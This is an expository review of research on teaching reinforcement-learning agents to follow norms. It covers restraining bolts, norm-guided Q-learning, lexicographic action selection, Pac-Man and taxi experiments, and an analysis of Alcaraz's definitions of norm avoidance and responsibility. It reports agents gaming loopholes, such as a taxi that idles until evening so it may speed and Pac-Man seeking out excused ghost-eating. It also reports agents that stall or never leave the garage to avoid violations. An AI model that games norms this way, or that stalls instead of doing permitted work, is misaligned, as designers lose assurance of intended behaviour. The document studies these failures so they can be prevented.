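An agent may still stall if it can't complete its task without a violation. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, describe a map on which every route to the market passes through a dangerous area. When the ban on dangerous areas is the only norm in force, the merchant circles near its home until the episode times out. It earns nothing for idling, but going to the market would violate the ban. An agent can therefore avoid every violation and still fail completely at its task.

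### Agents that stop to avoid a violation

van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, study a related loophole. Their agents follow programs instead of learning from reward, and must adapt when they adopt new norms. At each step, the agent takes an action that its program allows, provided that the action complies with the norms. If there is no such action, it takes any other action that complies. If there is none of those either, it performs a special action called "stop", which changes nothing.

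An agent weakly complies with a set of norms if all its transitions except stops satisfy them. Every agent weakly complies with every set of norms, since it stops whenever it would otherwise break one. For example, suppose a care robot must leave the patient's room as soon as the family enters, and must hold a device as soon as the physician asks. If both happen at once, the robot can stop and count as weakly compliant, although the family and the physician would each say it had broken a norm.

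Strong compliance also counts stops, and it distinguishes stopping from waiting. If a norm only forbids an agent to act, the agent can comply by waiting. It stops only when every option, including waiting, breaks some norm.

van Riemsdijk and colleagues show that not every agent can strongly comply with every set of norms. The care robot cannot, because it can perform only one action at a time. They prove that an agent strongly complies exactly when none of its runs reaches a state of conflict, in which each way of going on would require the agent to do something impossible, something forbidden or two things at once. Their agents look only one step ahead, so they can walk into a conflict that a planner would have avoided.

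Some sets of norms are safe for any agent. A set that only forbids particular actions at the next step is safe because the agent can always wait. A set of rules that require one action before another, such as sending a message before leaving a room, is also safe. But an agent can follow such a rule by waiting forever and doing neither, so strong compliance rules out aborting but does not ensure that the agent ever finishes its task.

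Violation specifications for achievement obligations have a similar gap. The formula *p* U *d* is true only if *d* occurs, so the merchant's automaton reaches its final state only if the sun sets during the run. If the run ends earlier, the automaton stays in q₁ and records no violation, even if the merchant never set out for the market. If an agent can end its own runs, the designer should therefore add a formula that treats an unmet duty at the end of a run as a violation.

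### Separate Q-functions for violations and reward

A restraining bolt mixes penalties with reward, so the designer has to find penalties of the right size. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, avoids this problem with norm-guided reinforcement learning, which keeps penalties separate from reward. The agent learns one Q-function from its reward and another from violations, which a theorem prover detects by reasoning about the norms that apply to each state and action. Among the actions with the best violation estimate, the agent picks the one with the best reward estimate.

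The size of the punishment then makes no difference. If the punishment for each violation is 10 instead of 1, every value in the violation Q-function becomes ten times as large, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

Earlier work had used the prover only as a filter, which removed forbidden actions after training. Neufeld points out that an agent with such a filter cannot plan around the norms. For example, a self-driving car might follow its route to a private road before the filter forbids it to continue. If the road behind it is one-way, it must break one rule or another. An agent that learns about violations during training can choose a different route at the start.

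The first version of the method recorded only whether a step contained a violation, and so could not handle contrary-to-duty obligations. When the game forced the merchant into a dangerous area, fighting and handing over its goods both counted as violating steps. The two actions tied, and the merchant fought because that earned more. Neufeld solved this with violation counting, which adds a stage to the choice of action:

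1. Keep the actions with the best estimate of future violating steps.
2. Of these, keep the actions that violate the fewest norms at this step.
3. Of these, choose the action with the highest expected reward.

Fighting breaks two norms and handing over the goods breaks one, so the merchant now hands them over.

Because the first stage counts future violations, the agent may break a norm deliberately. On a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant could enter the second one or avoid it and later have to pass through two more. It entered the second, which meant fewer violations in total. This choice depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, two violations that are three and six steps away count as 0.73 + 0.53 = 1.26, which is worse than one violation now. If they are seven and eight steps away, they count as only 0.91, so the agent would commit both of them later instead.

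The first stage also treats a step that breaks five norms as no worse than a step that breaks one. An agent can therefore prefer one step that breaks five norms to two steps that break one each. To avoid this, a designer would have to train the violation Q-function on the number of norms broken.

Running the theorem prover at every step is slow, so Neufeld also computes the number of violations in advance for each combination of action and relevant labels. This takes about half a second for the merchant's norms and cuts training time by more than 99%.

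### Choosing actions in order of priority

The procedure above is a form of lexicographic selection, in which the agent filters its actions through several Q-functions in strict order of priority. A later Q-function matters only when the earlier ones leave more than one action to choose from. Alcaraz builds on this kind of selection, using priority orders designed to prevent norm avoidance.

Thresholded lexicographic selection relaxes the order by giving each Q-function a threshold C. The agent compares actions by min(Q, C), so all actions with Q-values at or above the threshold count as equally good. The illustrative values below are for a tram in its depot. The tram must avoid collisions and, with lower priority, keep to its timetable. Its lowest priority is the reward for carrying passengers.

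| Action | Q for collisions | Q for timetable violations | Q for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the depot | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Drive slowly | −0.001 | −0.2 | 8 |
| Drive at normal speed | −0.002 | 0 | 10 |

The choice depends on the threshold for collisions, when the threshold for the timetable is 0:

- With a threshold of 0, only staying in the depot passes the first filter, so the tram stays there.
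- With a threshold of −0.0015, staying and driving slowly tie at −0.0015. Driving slowly is better for the timetable, so the tram drives slowly.
- With a threshold of −0.01, all three actions tie, and the tram drives at normal speed.

Neufeld's norm-guided agents use a threshold of 0 for violations. Since 0 is the highest possible value, this amounts to strict priority.

The first case shows how strict priority can make an agent ignore both its lower norms and its task. Neufeld and colleagues make the same argument about a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. No improvement in the lower norms can make up for even a tiny increase in collision risk, and every trip carries more risk than staying in the garage, so the car never leaves. A threshold prevents this, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

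### Computing the penalties for ordered norms

In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues combine separate Q-functions with restraining bolts in the ordered normative restraining bolt. The designer supplies violation specifications and ranks them. Each norm has its own Q-function, which receives a reward of −1 whenever the norm's automaton reaches a final state.

A policy that is optimal for all of these Q-functions at once provably minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. Such a policy exists if every state has an action that is best for all the norms. When norms conflict, there may be no such action, and the goal is then to minimise violations of the highest-ranked norm first, then of the second, and so on.

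The agent chooses actions using a weighted sum of the Q-functions, so the ranking must be translated into weights. An algorithm first finds the policies that are optimal for at least one set of weights. Linear programming then finds the smallest weights for which the desired policy beats all the others.

In one test, reaching the market before sunset ranked above staying out of dangerous areas, but the algorithm gave the first norm a weight of 15.5 and the second a weight of 57.5. The first presumably needed less weight because the rewards at the market already gave the merchant a reason to go there, so a large penalty does not always indicate an important norm. The merchant crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid and stayed out of another, although crossing that one would have brought more resources.

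The computed weights can be much smaller than the ones the group had earlier chosen by trial and error. The weight for the ban on dangerous areas fell from 5 to 2.9 and the weight for the duty to hand over goods fell from 120 to 67.7, yet the merchant still behaved correctly. Separate Q-functions also let an operator suspend a norm by setting its weight to 0, although the linear program may have to run again.

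The main drawback is that finding the weights takes a lot of computation. The number of policies to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each automaton multiplies the number of states. For two norms on the merchant's small map, the computation took about 2.5 hours, with up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

### Six sets of norms in Pac-Man

At the 2026 conference on Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning (KR), Neufeld and colleagues presented restraining bolts for agents that use neural networks. They searched for good weights by experiment because computing exact ones would be infeasible in a large environment.

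Their Pac-Man moves through a maze of 5 by 18 squares with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. It earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. Two power pellets temporarily make the ghosts edible, and each ghost eaten is worth 200 points. The researchers combined four norms into six sets:

- "Vegan" forbids eating ghosts.
- A permission makes an exception for blue ghosts, so that only orange ones remain forbidden.
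- "Hungry" requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- "Penalty" requires Pac-Man to pause for a turn after eating a ghost, which makes it a contrary-to-duty obligation under the vegan norm.

The agents learned with one of two standard methods, either a deep Q-network (DQN), which is a neural network that estimates Q-values, or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. The network's input was 83 features of the game and the states of the automata. For each set of norms, the researchers tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. They then trained 20 new policies with the best combination and tested each in 10,000 games. The table shows selected results as averages per game.

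| Norms | Method | Hungry norm violated | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| Vegan | DQN | n/a | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan, blue ghosts permitted | DQN | n/a | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | n/a | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 0.036 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.41 | 0.093 | 18% | 44 |
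| Hungry, vegan and penalty | PPO | 0.033 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

For the agent without norms, the two middle columns show how often it would have broken them. The vegan agent almost never ate a ghost and won more games than the agent without norms, but scored much lower. When the permission applied, the agent ate 1.9 blue ghosts per game, slightly more than the agent without norms did.

The hungry and vegan norms conflict, and hungry has priority, so the agent should ideally eat exactly one ghost per game. The PPO agent ate 1.03 on average. In 5.6% of games, it ate more than one. With the penalty norm added, it failed to pause only 0.003 times per game on average.

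The DQN agent handled the same conflict badly. It avoided violating the hungry norm in 59% of games but ate a ghost in at most 9%, so in about half of its games Pac-Man neither ate a ghost nor reached a score of 100. These games contain no violation of the hungry norm because the deadline never arrived, just as the merchant commits no violation if the run ends before sunset. Reporting only violations would make this agent look better than it was.

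To choose between penalties, the researchers scored each policy by a weighted sum in which the agent's share of the maximum game score has weight 1 and compliance with a norm of rank w has weight bʷ. They set b = 10, so compliance with the vegan norm has weight 10 and compliance with the hungry norm has weight 100. One percentage point more compliance with the hungry norm therefore offsets ten points less with the vegan norm. As b grows, the sum approaches strict priority for higher-ranked norms.

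They tested the effect of b on the set with the hungry norm, the vegan norm and the permission. A larger b improved compliance with the hungry norm only slightly, while violations of the lower norm rose considerably. This supports their view that strict priority can do a lot of harm for little benefit, but it does not reproduce the case of the car in the garage, because the agents kept playing and their scores rose.

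Searching for penalties also takes a lot of computation. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, and each of the 100 trials used five policies, so a search with training runs of that length needs around 2,500 core-hours. Agents given images of the maze instead of features learned the vegan norm, the permission and the hungry norm, but training failed for sets in which hungry and vegan conflict. The penalty for staying hungry comes long after the decision not to eat a ghost, which makes it hard for the agent to connect the two.

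### Repairing a trained agent

All these methods shape the agent's behaviour during training, so a new norm can require retraining. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, propose repairing the existing policy instead. When a violation occurs, their program makes an emergency plan that excludes further violations over a set number of future steps, or keeps the penalty for them as low as possible. The program uses answer set programming, in which the programmer states rules and a solver finds solutions that satisfy them. These policy fixes are meant to change as few of the agent's decisions as possible.

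Neufeld and colleagues note that policy fixes need an abstract model of the environment and work only for maintenance obligations. A plan that covers a limited number of steps can also miss later violations. In Pac-Man, agents with policy fixes ate 0.19 forbidden ghosts per game under the vegan norm, compared with 0.005 for PPO agents with a restraining bolt. When eating blue ghosts was permitted, the figures were closer, at 0.05 and 0.024. The restraining bolts needed more training steps but no model of the environment.

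*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) also uses answer set programming. Its supervising program can block forbidden actions, add punishments during training, or both. The paper builds on this program to explain the agent's behaviour in terms of the norms. The agent's Q-values cannot provide such explanations because they give the expected number of violations but not which norms are involved.

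## What counts as avoiding a norm without violating it?

An agent can learn to violate no norms and still do something its designer would object to. Alcaraz found an example while testing the judge, the component that checks the agent's state against each norm. A simulated taxi had learned to delay picking up its passenger until the evening, when an exception would let it drive fast.

### A taxi that waits for the evening

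The taxi moves on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, each of which is road, pavement or wall. At every step it chooses one of four directions and one of two speeds, slow or fast. A slow step costs 1 point, a fast step costs 0.5, and driving into a wall costs 10. The taxi has 60 steps in which to collect a passenger and take them to a building, for which it earns 100 points. Three norms apply:

- F(pavement): the taxi must not drive on the pavement. This norm has no exception.
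- F(speeding): the taxi must not drive fast, unless it is late.
- F(stop | road): the taxi must not stop on the road to let someone in or out, unless it is in service and has no parking spot nearby.

Constitutive norms define the terms in these exceptions. The first 10 steps count as morning, the next 5 as day, the next 25 as evening and the last 20 as night. The taxi is in service during the day and in the evening. It counts as late whenever it has a passenger on board in the evening, regardless of what it did earlier.

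The agent can choose between two passengers. To pick up the first, it must stop illegally on the road. The second gets in at a parking spot, which is legal, but the agent loses 5 points because this passenger has to walk there.

The taxi chooses actions by lexicographic selection, which minimises violations first and then maximises reward. Alcaraz trained it for 2,000,000 steps in each of two versions of the grid, Taxi-A and Taxi-B, and then observed the trained policy in a separate run. Alcaraz used two more variants to test other features.

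| Variant | What differs | What the taxi learned |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Every step costs points | To deliver the passenger for a return of 77, with no violations |
| Taxi-B | Steps cost nothing until the taxi has a passenger | To wait for the evening and then drive fast, for a return of 140.5, with no violations |
| Taxi-C | With a probability of 10%, the speed limit applies even to a late taxi | To obey the limit when this happens |
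| Taxi-D | The grid has a short cut across the pavement | To keep off the pavement |

In Taxi-A, waiting for the evening does not improve the taxi's return. Each step of waiting loses 1 point, which is as much as the taxi gains by taking two later steps fast. The best possible return without a violation is 79. The taxi falls 2 points short because its clock advances only every five steps, so it cannot tell when the morning is about to end.

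Taxi-B removes the penalty for steps taken while the taxi is empty. To help the agent learn, it also adds a pickup reward of 50 points on the road and 45 at the parking spot. Early in training, violations and reward both fell, because the taxi had learned not to pick up the passenger on the road but had not yet found the one at the parking spot. Once it found that passenger, its reward rose to the highest return possible without a violation.

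That return of 140.5 consists of 45 points for the pickup and 100 for the delivery, minus 4.5, which fits nine fast steps. Had the taxi taken those steps slowly, it would have lost 9 points instead and ended with 136. The taxi therefore idles until the evening for about 3% more reward.

Alcaraz also trained an agent that keeps every action whose violation estimate is within a set tolerance margin of the best one. With a margin of 1, this agent took the short cut across the pavement in Taxi-D and earned more than the strict agent. The short cut appears in the records as one violation, so a designer can notice it and reduce the margin. The taxi that waits for the evening has a violation count of 0, so a designer can't detect the waiting from recorded violations.

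### Other exceptions that agents can bring about

Alcaraz finds the same incentive in the "vegan" Pac-Man of Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), a forerunner of the Pac-Man agents described above. This Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but when it is next to an orange ghost, it may eat that ghost to protect itself. The exception is meant as a last resort, but eating ghosts earns extra points, so Pac-Man gains by walking up to orange ghosts. In the later experiments, the permission covered all blue ghosts wherever they were. Those agents could not bring about the exception themselves, because Pac-Man cannot change a ghost's colour.

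Logicians were discussing agents of this kind in the 1990s. *Deliberate Robbery, or the Calculating Samaritan* (van der Torre and Tan, 1998) introduces a robber who deliberates about what to do. The title alludes to the puzzle of the Good Samaritan, which resembles Forrester's puzzle about gentle killing. One ought to help a man who has been robbed, but helping such a man implies that there was a robbery, so standard deontic logic seems to make the robbery obligatory too.

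Van der Torre and Tan analyze their example using a logic of desires for planning agents, where some goals apply only in certain contexts. They show that two proposed ways of reasoning about such preferences lead to counterintuitive conclusions. An agent with context-dependent goals needs to distinguish contexts it merely finds itself in from those it can create. For Alcaraz, the most notable step in the logicians' discussion of norm avoidance is the idea that an agent controls only some states.

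People avoid norms too. Dog adoptions rose around the world during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly, Alcaraz notes, because people wanted a way around the restrictions on going outside. People who adopted a dog for that reason followed the rules but not their spirit, while those who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it.

A law could hardly distinguish between these people, since they can lie about their motives and have a right to own a dog whatever their motive. Alcaraz argues that neither obstacle exists for artificial agents, which have no rights and cannot have insincere intentions. Designers can therefore require them to behave ideally, not just permissibly.

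### Definition 20

Alcaraz and colleagues describe norm avoidance informally as following a norm's formal rules while exploiting loopholes to get round its purpose. A program cannot check this directly, because the purpose of a norm is usually not written down anywhere. The thesis therefore offers a definition in terms of exceptions, causes, paths and goals, which Alcaraz calls preliminary. According to this definition, number 20 in the thesis, a transition (s, a, s') is norm avoidant if a norm n is defeated, the transition does not comply with n, and at least one of the following conditions is not met:

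1. External causes have defeated n, and no alternative path that complies with n leads to one of the agent's goal states.
2. The defeat of n happened on a path to one of the agent's goal states that complies fully, and every alternative compliant path would defeat n as well.

The requirements before the list limit the definition to excused failures, for which C and D are both −1. A transition that violates or complies with the norm is therefore never norm avoidant. The numbered conditions describe legitimate uses of an exception.

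Condition 1, the external-cause condition, applies when the agent is not responsible for the norm's defeat. Alcaraz tests responsibility by comparing the agent's action with the other actions open to it. But an external cause is not enough. If an obstacle blocks the road and there is a detour, a car should take the detour rather than drive on the pavement, even if the detour is longer.

Condition 2, the side-effect condition, covers agents that caused the exception while doing something else. Alcaraz explains that an agent responsible for the defeat should have had legitimate intentions, such as completing another task that was impossible without defeating the norm. The person who wanted a dog anyway and can now go for walks is in a similar position.

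Both conditions refer to goal states, in which the agent achieves an objective that the designer listed. An outcome that brings reward is not necessarily a goal, so carrying more passengers does not justify the tram's speeding.

### Is one failed condition enough?

Taken literally, the definition rules out behaviour that Alcaraz considers correct. In one of the thesis's test cases, a car may not drive on the pavement unless the road is blocked. The road is blocked and there is no other route, so the car can reach its destination only by driving on the pavement, which Alcaraz marks as correct.

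The car meets the external-cause condition because it did not put the obstacle there and no compliant path leads to its destination. It does not meet the side-effect condition, which requires a fully compliant path to a goal, because no such path exists. At least one condition is therefore not met, so under the literal wording the car is avoiding the norm.

Under the literal wording, no agent may use an exception in any case, because it would have to meet both conditions, which is impossible. The external-cause condition requires that something other than the agent defeated the norm, while the side-effect condition, as Alcaraz explains it, is about norms that the agent defeated itself.

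Alcaraz makes a similar point when choosing the test cases. The thesis leaves out every combination in which both an external cause and the path to a second goal would defeat the norm, because the external cause has already defeated it. Under the literal reading, then, every use of an exception is norm avoidance, so the exceptions serve no purpose.

The definition works much better if a transition is norm avoidant only when neither condition holds, so that meeting either one is enough to excuse it. The two readings differ only in where the "not" goes: "at least one condition is not met" or "it is not the case that at least one condition is met". The table applies both readings to four cases. Three are from the thesis, and the fourth is the example above of the tram delayed by a lorry.

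| Non-compliant step | External-cause condition | Side-effect condition | Avoidant if at least one fails? | Avoidant if neither holds? | Alcaraz's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car drives on the pavement because the road is blocked and there is no other route | Holds | Fails | Yes | No | Correct |
| A tram waits for more passengers and then speeds | Fails | Fails | Yes | Yes | Incorrect |
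| A tram delayed by a lorry speeds | Holds | Fails | Yes | No | n/a |
| A household shares energy with its neighbours and then buys more | Fails | Holds | Yes | No | Correct |

The tram that waits for more passengers acts unacceptably under both readings. It fails the external-cause condition because it made itself late. It also fails the side-effect condition because no other goal required it to wait, and it could have reached the next stop on schedule by leaving on time and obeying the limit.

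The readings differ on the tram delayed by a lorry. This tram did not cause the delay, and it can no longer arrive on schedule without speeding. Under the literal reading, it avoids the norm, as the other tram does. Under the "neither" reading, its speeding is legitimate, so the definition distinguishes the two trams as intended.

The household in the last row runs a control program that draws energy from a shared pool. The household may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than its optimal amount from the pool. It has two goals. One is to help the neighbours, which the program does by leaving them some of the pool's energy. This breaks no norm, but it makes buying from the grid permissible. The other goal is to store energy for when prices rise, which the program can do only by buying it.

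Alcaraz thinks the household should achieve both goals, but accepts that others may disagree. The "neither" reading is consistent with that judgement because the exception was a side effect of helping the neighbours. If the household had taken less from the pool only to be allowed to buy, the purchase would be wrong under both readings.

The thesis supports both readings. In explaining the definition, Alcaraz says that the agent should not be responsible for the defeat, and that if it is, it should have had a legitimate reason. This treats the side-effect condition as a second possible excuse, which supports the "neither" reading. But in the next paragraph Alcaraz asks how to ensure that an agent meets both conditions, which fits the literal wording.

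The test cases are better evidence of what Alcaraz means than a literal reading of the definition. The thesis defines correct behaviour as achieving as many objectives as possible while respecting the criteria in the definition, but under the literal reading, some of the behaviour marked as correct would count as norm avoidant.

### Which goal does the side-effect condition mean?

The "neither" reading also leaves a gap in the side-effect condition, which mentions a path to "one of the agent's goal states" and then an alternative path, but does not specify where the alternative path should lead. If an agent has two goals, the verdict can depend on that destination.

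In another test case from the thesis, the tram is at a very busy stop. Its goals are to serve the people who arrive there and to reach the next stop on schedule. If it waits, it becomes late and may speed. It can instead obey the limit and make up the time with a shorter stay at the next stop, where fewer people are waiting. Alcaraz marks obeying the limit as correct, so speeding should count as norm avoidance here.

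The tram made itself late, so only the side-effect condition could excuse its speeding. It became late on a fully compliant path to serving the passengers, which satisfies the first half of the condition. The second half depends on the destination of the alternative path:

- If the path has to lead to serving the passengers, there is no alternative, because the tram cannot serve them without waiting. The condition holds, and the speeding is excused.
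- If the path has to lead to the next stop on schedule, there is an alternative, because the tram could have left on time and obeyed the limit. The condition fails, and the speeding is norm avoidant.

Only the second answer matches Alcaraz's judgement. It is also more natural, because the tram speeds in order to arrive on schedule, and the alternative should be another way of doing that. The choice of answer makes no difference for the household, which cannot help its neighbours or store energy without defeating the norm, so buying is excused either way.

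The first half of the condition also needs to be restricted to goals other than the one the non-compliant step serves. If the taxi's building were so far away that no taxi could reach it before evening, every compliant path to it would include some evening driving with a passenger on board, which defeats the speed norm. If delivering the passenger counted as the goal in both halves, a taxi that had idled all day could then drive fast and be excused, even though it could have delivered its passenger slowly. The restriction fits Alcaraz's explanation, which refers to another task.

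With these points settled, the definition can be restated. If a transition does not comply with a defeated norm, and it serves a goal g, then it is norm avoidant unless one of these excuses applies:

1. External causes defeated the norm, and no compliant path leads to g.
2. The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to a different goal, and no compliant path leads to g without defeating the norm.

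This version agrees with Alcaraz's judgement in all six of the thesis's test cases, but it keeps one weakness of the original. Suppose the neighbours repay the household's energy later, so that it would have enough in store without buying any. This path complies with the norm and achieves both goals. However, it begins with the household taking less than its optimal amount, which defeats the norm, so it does not count as an alternative under excuse 2. The household could therefore buy from the grid unnecessarily and be excused, which conflicts with Alcaraz's stated aim that an agent should favour a fully compliant path to its goal wherever one exists. Adding "and no compliant path leads to g from the agent's present state" to excuse 2 would fix this without changing the six verdicts.

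### The same transition can get different verdicts

Definition 20 is worded as a property of transitions, but how it classifies a transition also depends on what happened before and on what else the agent could have done. Under it, the same speeding step can therefore count against the tram that waited for passengers but not against the one delayed by a lorry.

The alternatives start from different states. For the tram delayed by the lorry, the question is whether it can still arrive on schedule without speeding, so the relevant paths start when it is already late. For the tram at the busy stop, the alternative is to leave on time, and that path starts at the stop, before the norm was defeated. A program that searched only paths from the late state would miss it. The definition does not specify a starting point for either condition.

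Norm avoidance is harder to compute than violation because a function for it would need a record of how the exception came about, while the functions C, D and V need only the current transition and the norm. Restraining bolts solve a similar problem by adding the states of automata to the state of the environment. Alcaraz's agents instead keep a record that they were responsible for defeating a norm.

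The definition also applies only to the step that fails to comply, so waiting at the stop is not in itself norm avoidant. One of the tram's four plans, to leave on time and speed, contains a violation, and another, to wait and then speed, contains a norm-avoidant step. If the agent discards both, the remaining plans return 10 and 4, so it chooses the higher return by leaving on time and obeying the limit. A learning agent could reach the same result if the penalty for the norm-avoidant step were large enough, because Q-learning would pass the penalty back to the decision to wait.

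Neither the original definition nor the restated one refers to the agent's intent. A tram that stays at the stop because of a random exploratory action, and then speeds, avoids the norm just as much as one that has learned to do so. The definition can therefore be applied to agents whose motives nobody can inspect, but the result depends heavily on the designer's list of goals. The tram should leave an ordinary stop on time, because extra passengers there only bring reward, but it should wait at the busy stop, because serving the passengers there is on the list.

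### Permissions that are not a last resort

Under Definition 20, an agent can count as avoiding a norm even if it did nothing to bring about an exception, provided it uses the exception when it has a compliant path to its goal. This seems right for a car that drives on the pavement when there is a detour, but wrong for permissions that people are meant to use freely.

For example, the Pac-Man that may eat blue ghosts did not choose their colour, so the cause of the exception is external. But it can win by eating all the food pellets and leaving the ghosts alone, so if winning is its only goal, a compliant path exists, and eating any blue ghost is norm avoidance. The owner of a cottage by the sea is in the same position. If the goal is only to have a habitable cottage, putting up the permitted fence is norm avoidance. The designer can prevent these verdicts by listing "eat blue ghosts" or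 "have a fence" as a goal, but would have to add such a goal for every permission the agent should be free to use.

These verdicts follow from Alcaraz's view that artificial agents should behave ideally, but they are hard to reconcile with the thesis's definition of violation, which treats a permission as a true exception that removes the duty. If no duty remains, the agent has no obvious reason to prefer compliance. Definition 20 instead requires the agent to comply as far as it can even after the norm is defeated, as if the norm were a prima facie duty that still carried some weight. The violation count and the definition of norm avoidance therefore give the designer different answers. This does no harm in the car example, because driving on the pavement is dangerous even when it is legal, but there is no similar objection to the fence.

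### Loopholes without exceptions

Definition 20 is narrower than the informal description by Alcaraz and colleagues, which covers any loophole, because it requires the loophole to involve an exception. For example, no exception applied to the Pac-Man agents that neither ate a ghost nor reached the score at which the hungry norm fell due. Their behaviour is therefore not norm avoidant under Definition 20, though it fits the informal description.

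One of Alcaraz's own examples also falls outside Definition 20. The thesis cites a 2024 paper by Neufeld as an observed case of norm avoidance. In that paper, an agent entered normative deadlocks that it could have avoided, where every option breaks some norm, and then committed violations. The deadlock gives the agent an excuse, but the agent still violates a norm, so the definition does not apply. The principle of Forbidden Conflict fits this case better because it classes the earlier step that led into the deadlock as wrong.

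## When is the agent responsible for the exception it uses?

Under Definition 20, an agent may use an exception brought about by external causes if no compliant path leads to its goal. To apply this rule, a program must be able to tell whether a cause was external. Alcaraz tests for this in Definition 22 by comparing the agent's action with the other actions available in the same state. The agent is responsible for the norm's defeat if another action would have made that defeat less likely.

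### Estimating the chance of defeat

For each norm n, the agent learns a Q-function called Q_D from the function D, which is −1 when the norm is defeated. An agent that takes action a in state s is responsible for the defeat of n if

Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n) for at least one action x in A(s).

Ordinary Q-learning adds up the signals along a path. The update for Q_D passes back the minimum instead:

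Q_D(s, a, n) ← Q_D(s, a, n) + α [ min( D(s, a, s', n), max Q_D(s', a', n) ) − Q_D(s, a, n) ]

If the norm is defeated in the current transition, the minimum is −1 whatever happens later. Otherwise it is the best estimate in the next state. Once the estimates have converged, Q_D(s, a, n) is minus the probability that an exception will ever defeat the norm, assuming that the agent takes action a and then does all it can to prevent this. A value of −0.2 means a 20% chance of defeat.

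Because of this assumption, an agent does not become responsible merely by reaching a state where it could defeat a norm. When the tram pulls in at a stop, Q_D stays at 0 because the tram can still leave on time.

Alcaraz chose the minimum because a defeated norm stays defeated in the test environments, so D is −1 at every later step. Suppose a lorry has already made the tram late, and two lines lead to the next stop:

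| Line | Values of D | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Long | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −5 | −1 |

If Q_D used the sum, a tram on the long line would count as responsible for the defeat, even though it was already late when it chose a line. Q_D uses the minimum instead, so both lines have the same value and the tram is not responsible.

When Alcaraz applies the same update to non-compliance, taking the minimum makes one failure count as much as ten, so an agent that cannot avoid a later failure has no reason to avoid one now. For violations that follow one another or last for some time, Alcaraz suggests adding up the values instead.

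### Which failures to comply count

The function D_r(s, a, n) is −1 if the agent is responsible for the defeat of norm n, and 0 otherwise. The agent carries the −1 forward to later steps because it usually brings about an exception some time before using it.

Alcaraz then defines a restricted compliance signal, C†, which counts non-compliance with a norm only if the agent itself defeated that norm. C†(s, a, s', n) is −1 if D_r(s, a, n) is −1 and Q_C(s, a, n) is below 0. Q_C is a Q-function for non-compliance, learned with the minimum update. It is negative if the agent fails to comply now or may be unable to avoid failing later. The agent must first learn Q_C and Q_D, and then trains another Q-function, Q_C†, on the new signal.

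For the tram, the functions have these values:

| Situation and action | Q_D | D_r | Q_C | C† |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the stop: leave on time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the stop: wait for more passengers | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Late after waiting: speed | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Late after waiting: obey the limit | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Late because of a lorry: speed | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Late because of a lorry: obey the limit | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

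Unlike C, D and V, C† distinguishes between the two late trams. Speeding counts against the tram that waited but not against the one the lorry delayed.

This does not yet guarantee that the tram leaves on time. In Alcaraz's simplest method, the agent first minimises violations, then minimises the non-compliance counted by C†, and then maximises reward. At the stop, waiting has a Q_C† of 0 because the tram can still obey the limit afterwards. Leaving also has a Q_C† of 0, so the agent chooses the action with the higher estimated reward. Alcaraz's update for reward takes the maximum over all later actions, including those the agent will later rule out. The resulting estimates are 14 for waiting and 12 for leaving. The tram therefore waits, cannot speed because of C†, and follows the worst plan, which returns 4 and misses the goal.

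If the maximum covered only the actions that pass the earlier filters, waiting would be worth 4 and leaving 10, and the tram would leave on time. The problem does not arise in the thesis's own version of the tram, where waiting always leads to speeding, so Q_C† is already −1 for waiting.

### Memory and the state

The two late trams may be in the same state. D_r takes only a state, an action and a norm as input, so it cannot depend on the tram's history, as it is supposed to. A table for Q_C† has the same problem because it has only one entry for speeding when late. If lorries cause a quarter of the late arrivals during training, this entry settles at about −0.75. The entry for obeying the limit is 0, so the agent obeys it in both cases, and the tram delayed by a lorry loses its exception.

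Adding the record to the state fixes this, because "late through its own action" and "late through other causes" become different states. The record needs one yes-or-no entry for each norm, and each entry can double the number of states, so ten norms can multiply it by 1,024.

### When defeat is a matter of chance

Suppose that traffic makes the tram late on 20% of trips if it leaves at once and on 50% if it waits. Q_D is then −0.2 for leaving and −0.5 for waiting. A tram that leaves at once and gets stuck in traffic is not responsible for its lateness, so it may speed, whereas a tram that waits is responsible.

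Streit's *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT* gives a reason for comparing probabilities in this way. STIT ("sees to it that") logics describe what an agent brings about. Two of the definitions of responsibility that Streit examines require that the agent could have guaranteed a different outcome. They would excuse the tram for waiting, because it cannot guarantee that it will be on time. In Streit's counterexample, two people must shoot at a victim, and each can load a blank or a bullet. One bullet might kill the victim, and two certainly will. Both people load bullets and the victim dies. Neither could have guaranteed the victim's survival, but each could have made the death less likely by loading a blank, and Streit holds that this is enough for responsibility.

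Streit also requires the outcome to have occurred, whereas the formula in Definition 22 compares only estimates. If the tram waits on 100 trips, it will be late on about 50 of them, but D_r is −1 on all 100. If the tram waits, is still on schedule, and then meets a lorry that blocks the track for ten minutes, C† still counts the tram's speeding, even though the lorry alone made it late. Even of the 50 late trips, about 20 would have been late without the wait, assuming that waiting never prevents a delay. A designer could at least erase the record once the risk from waiting has passed.

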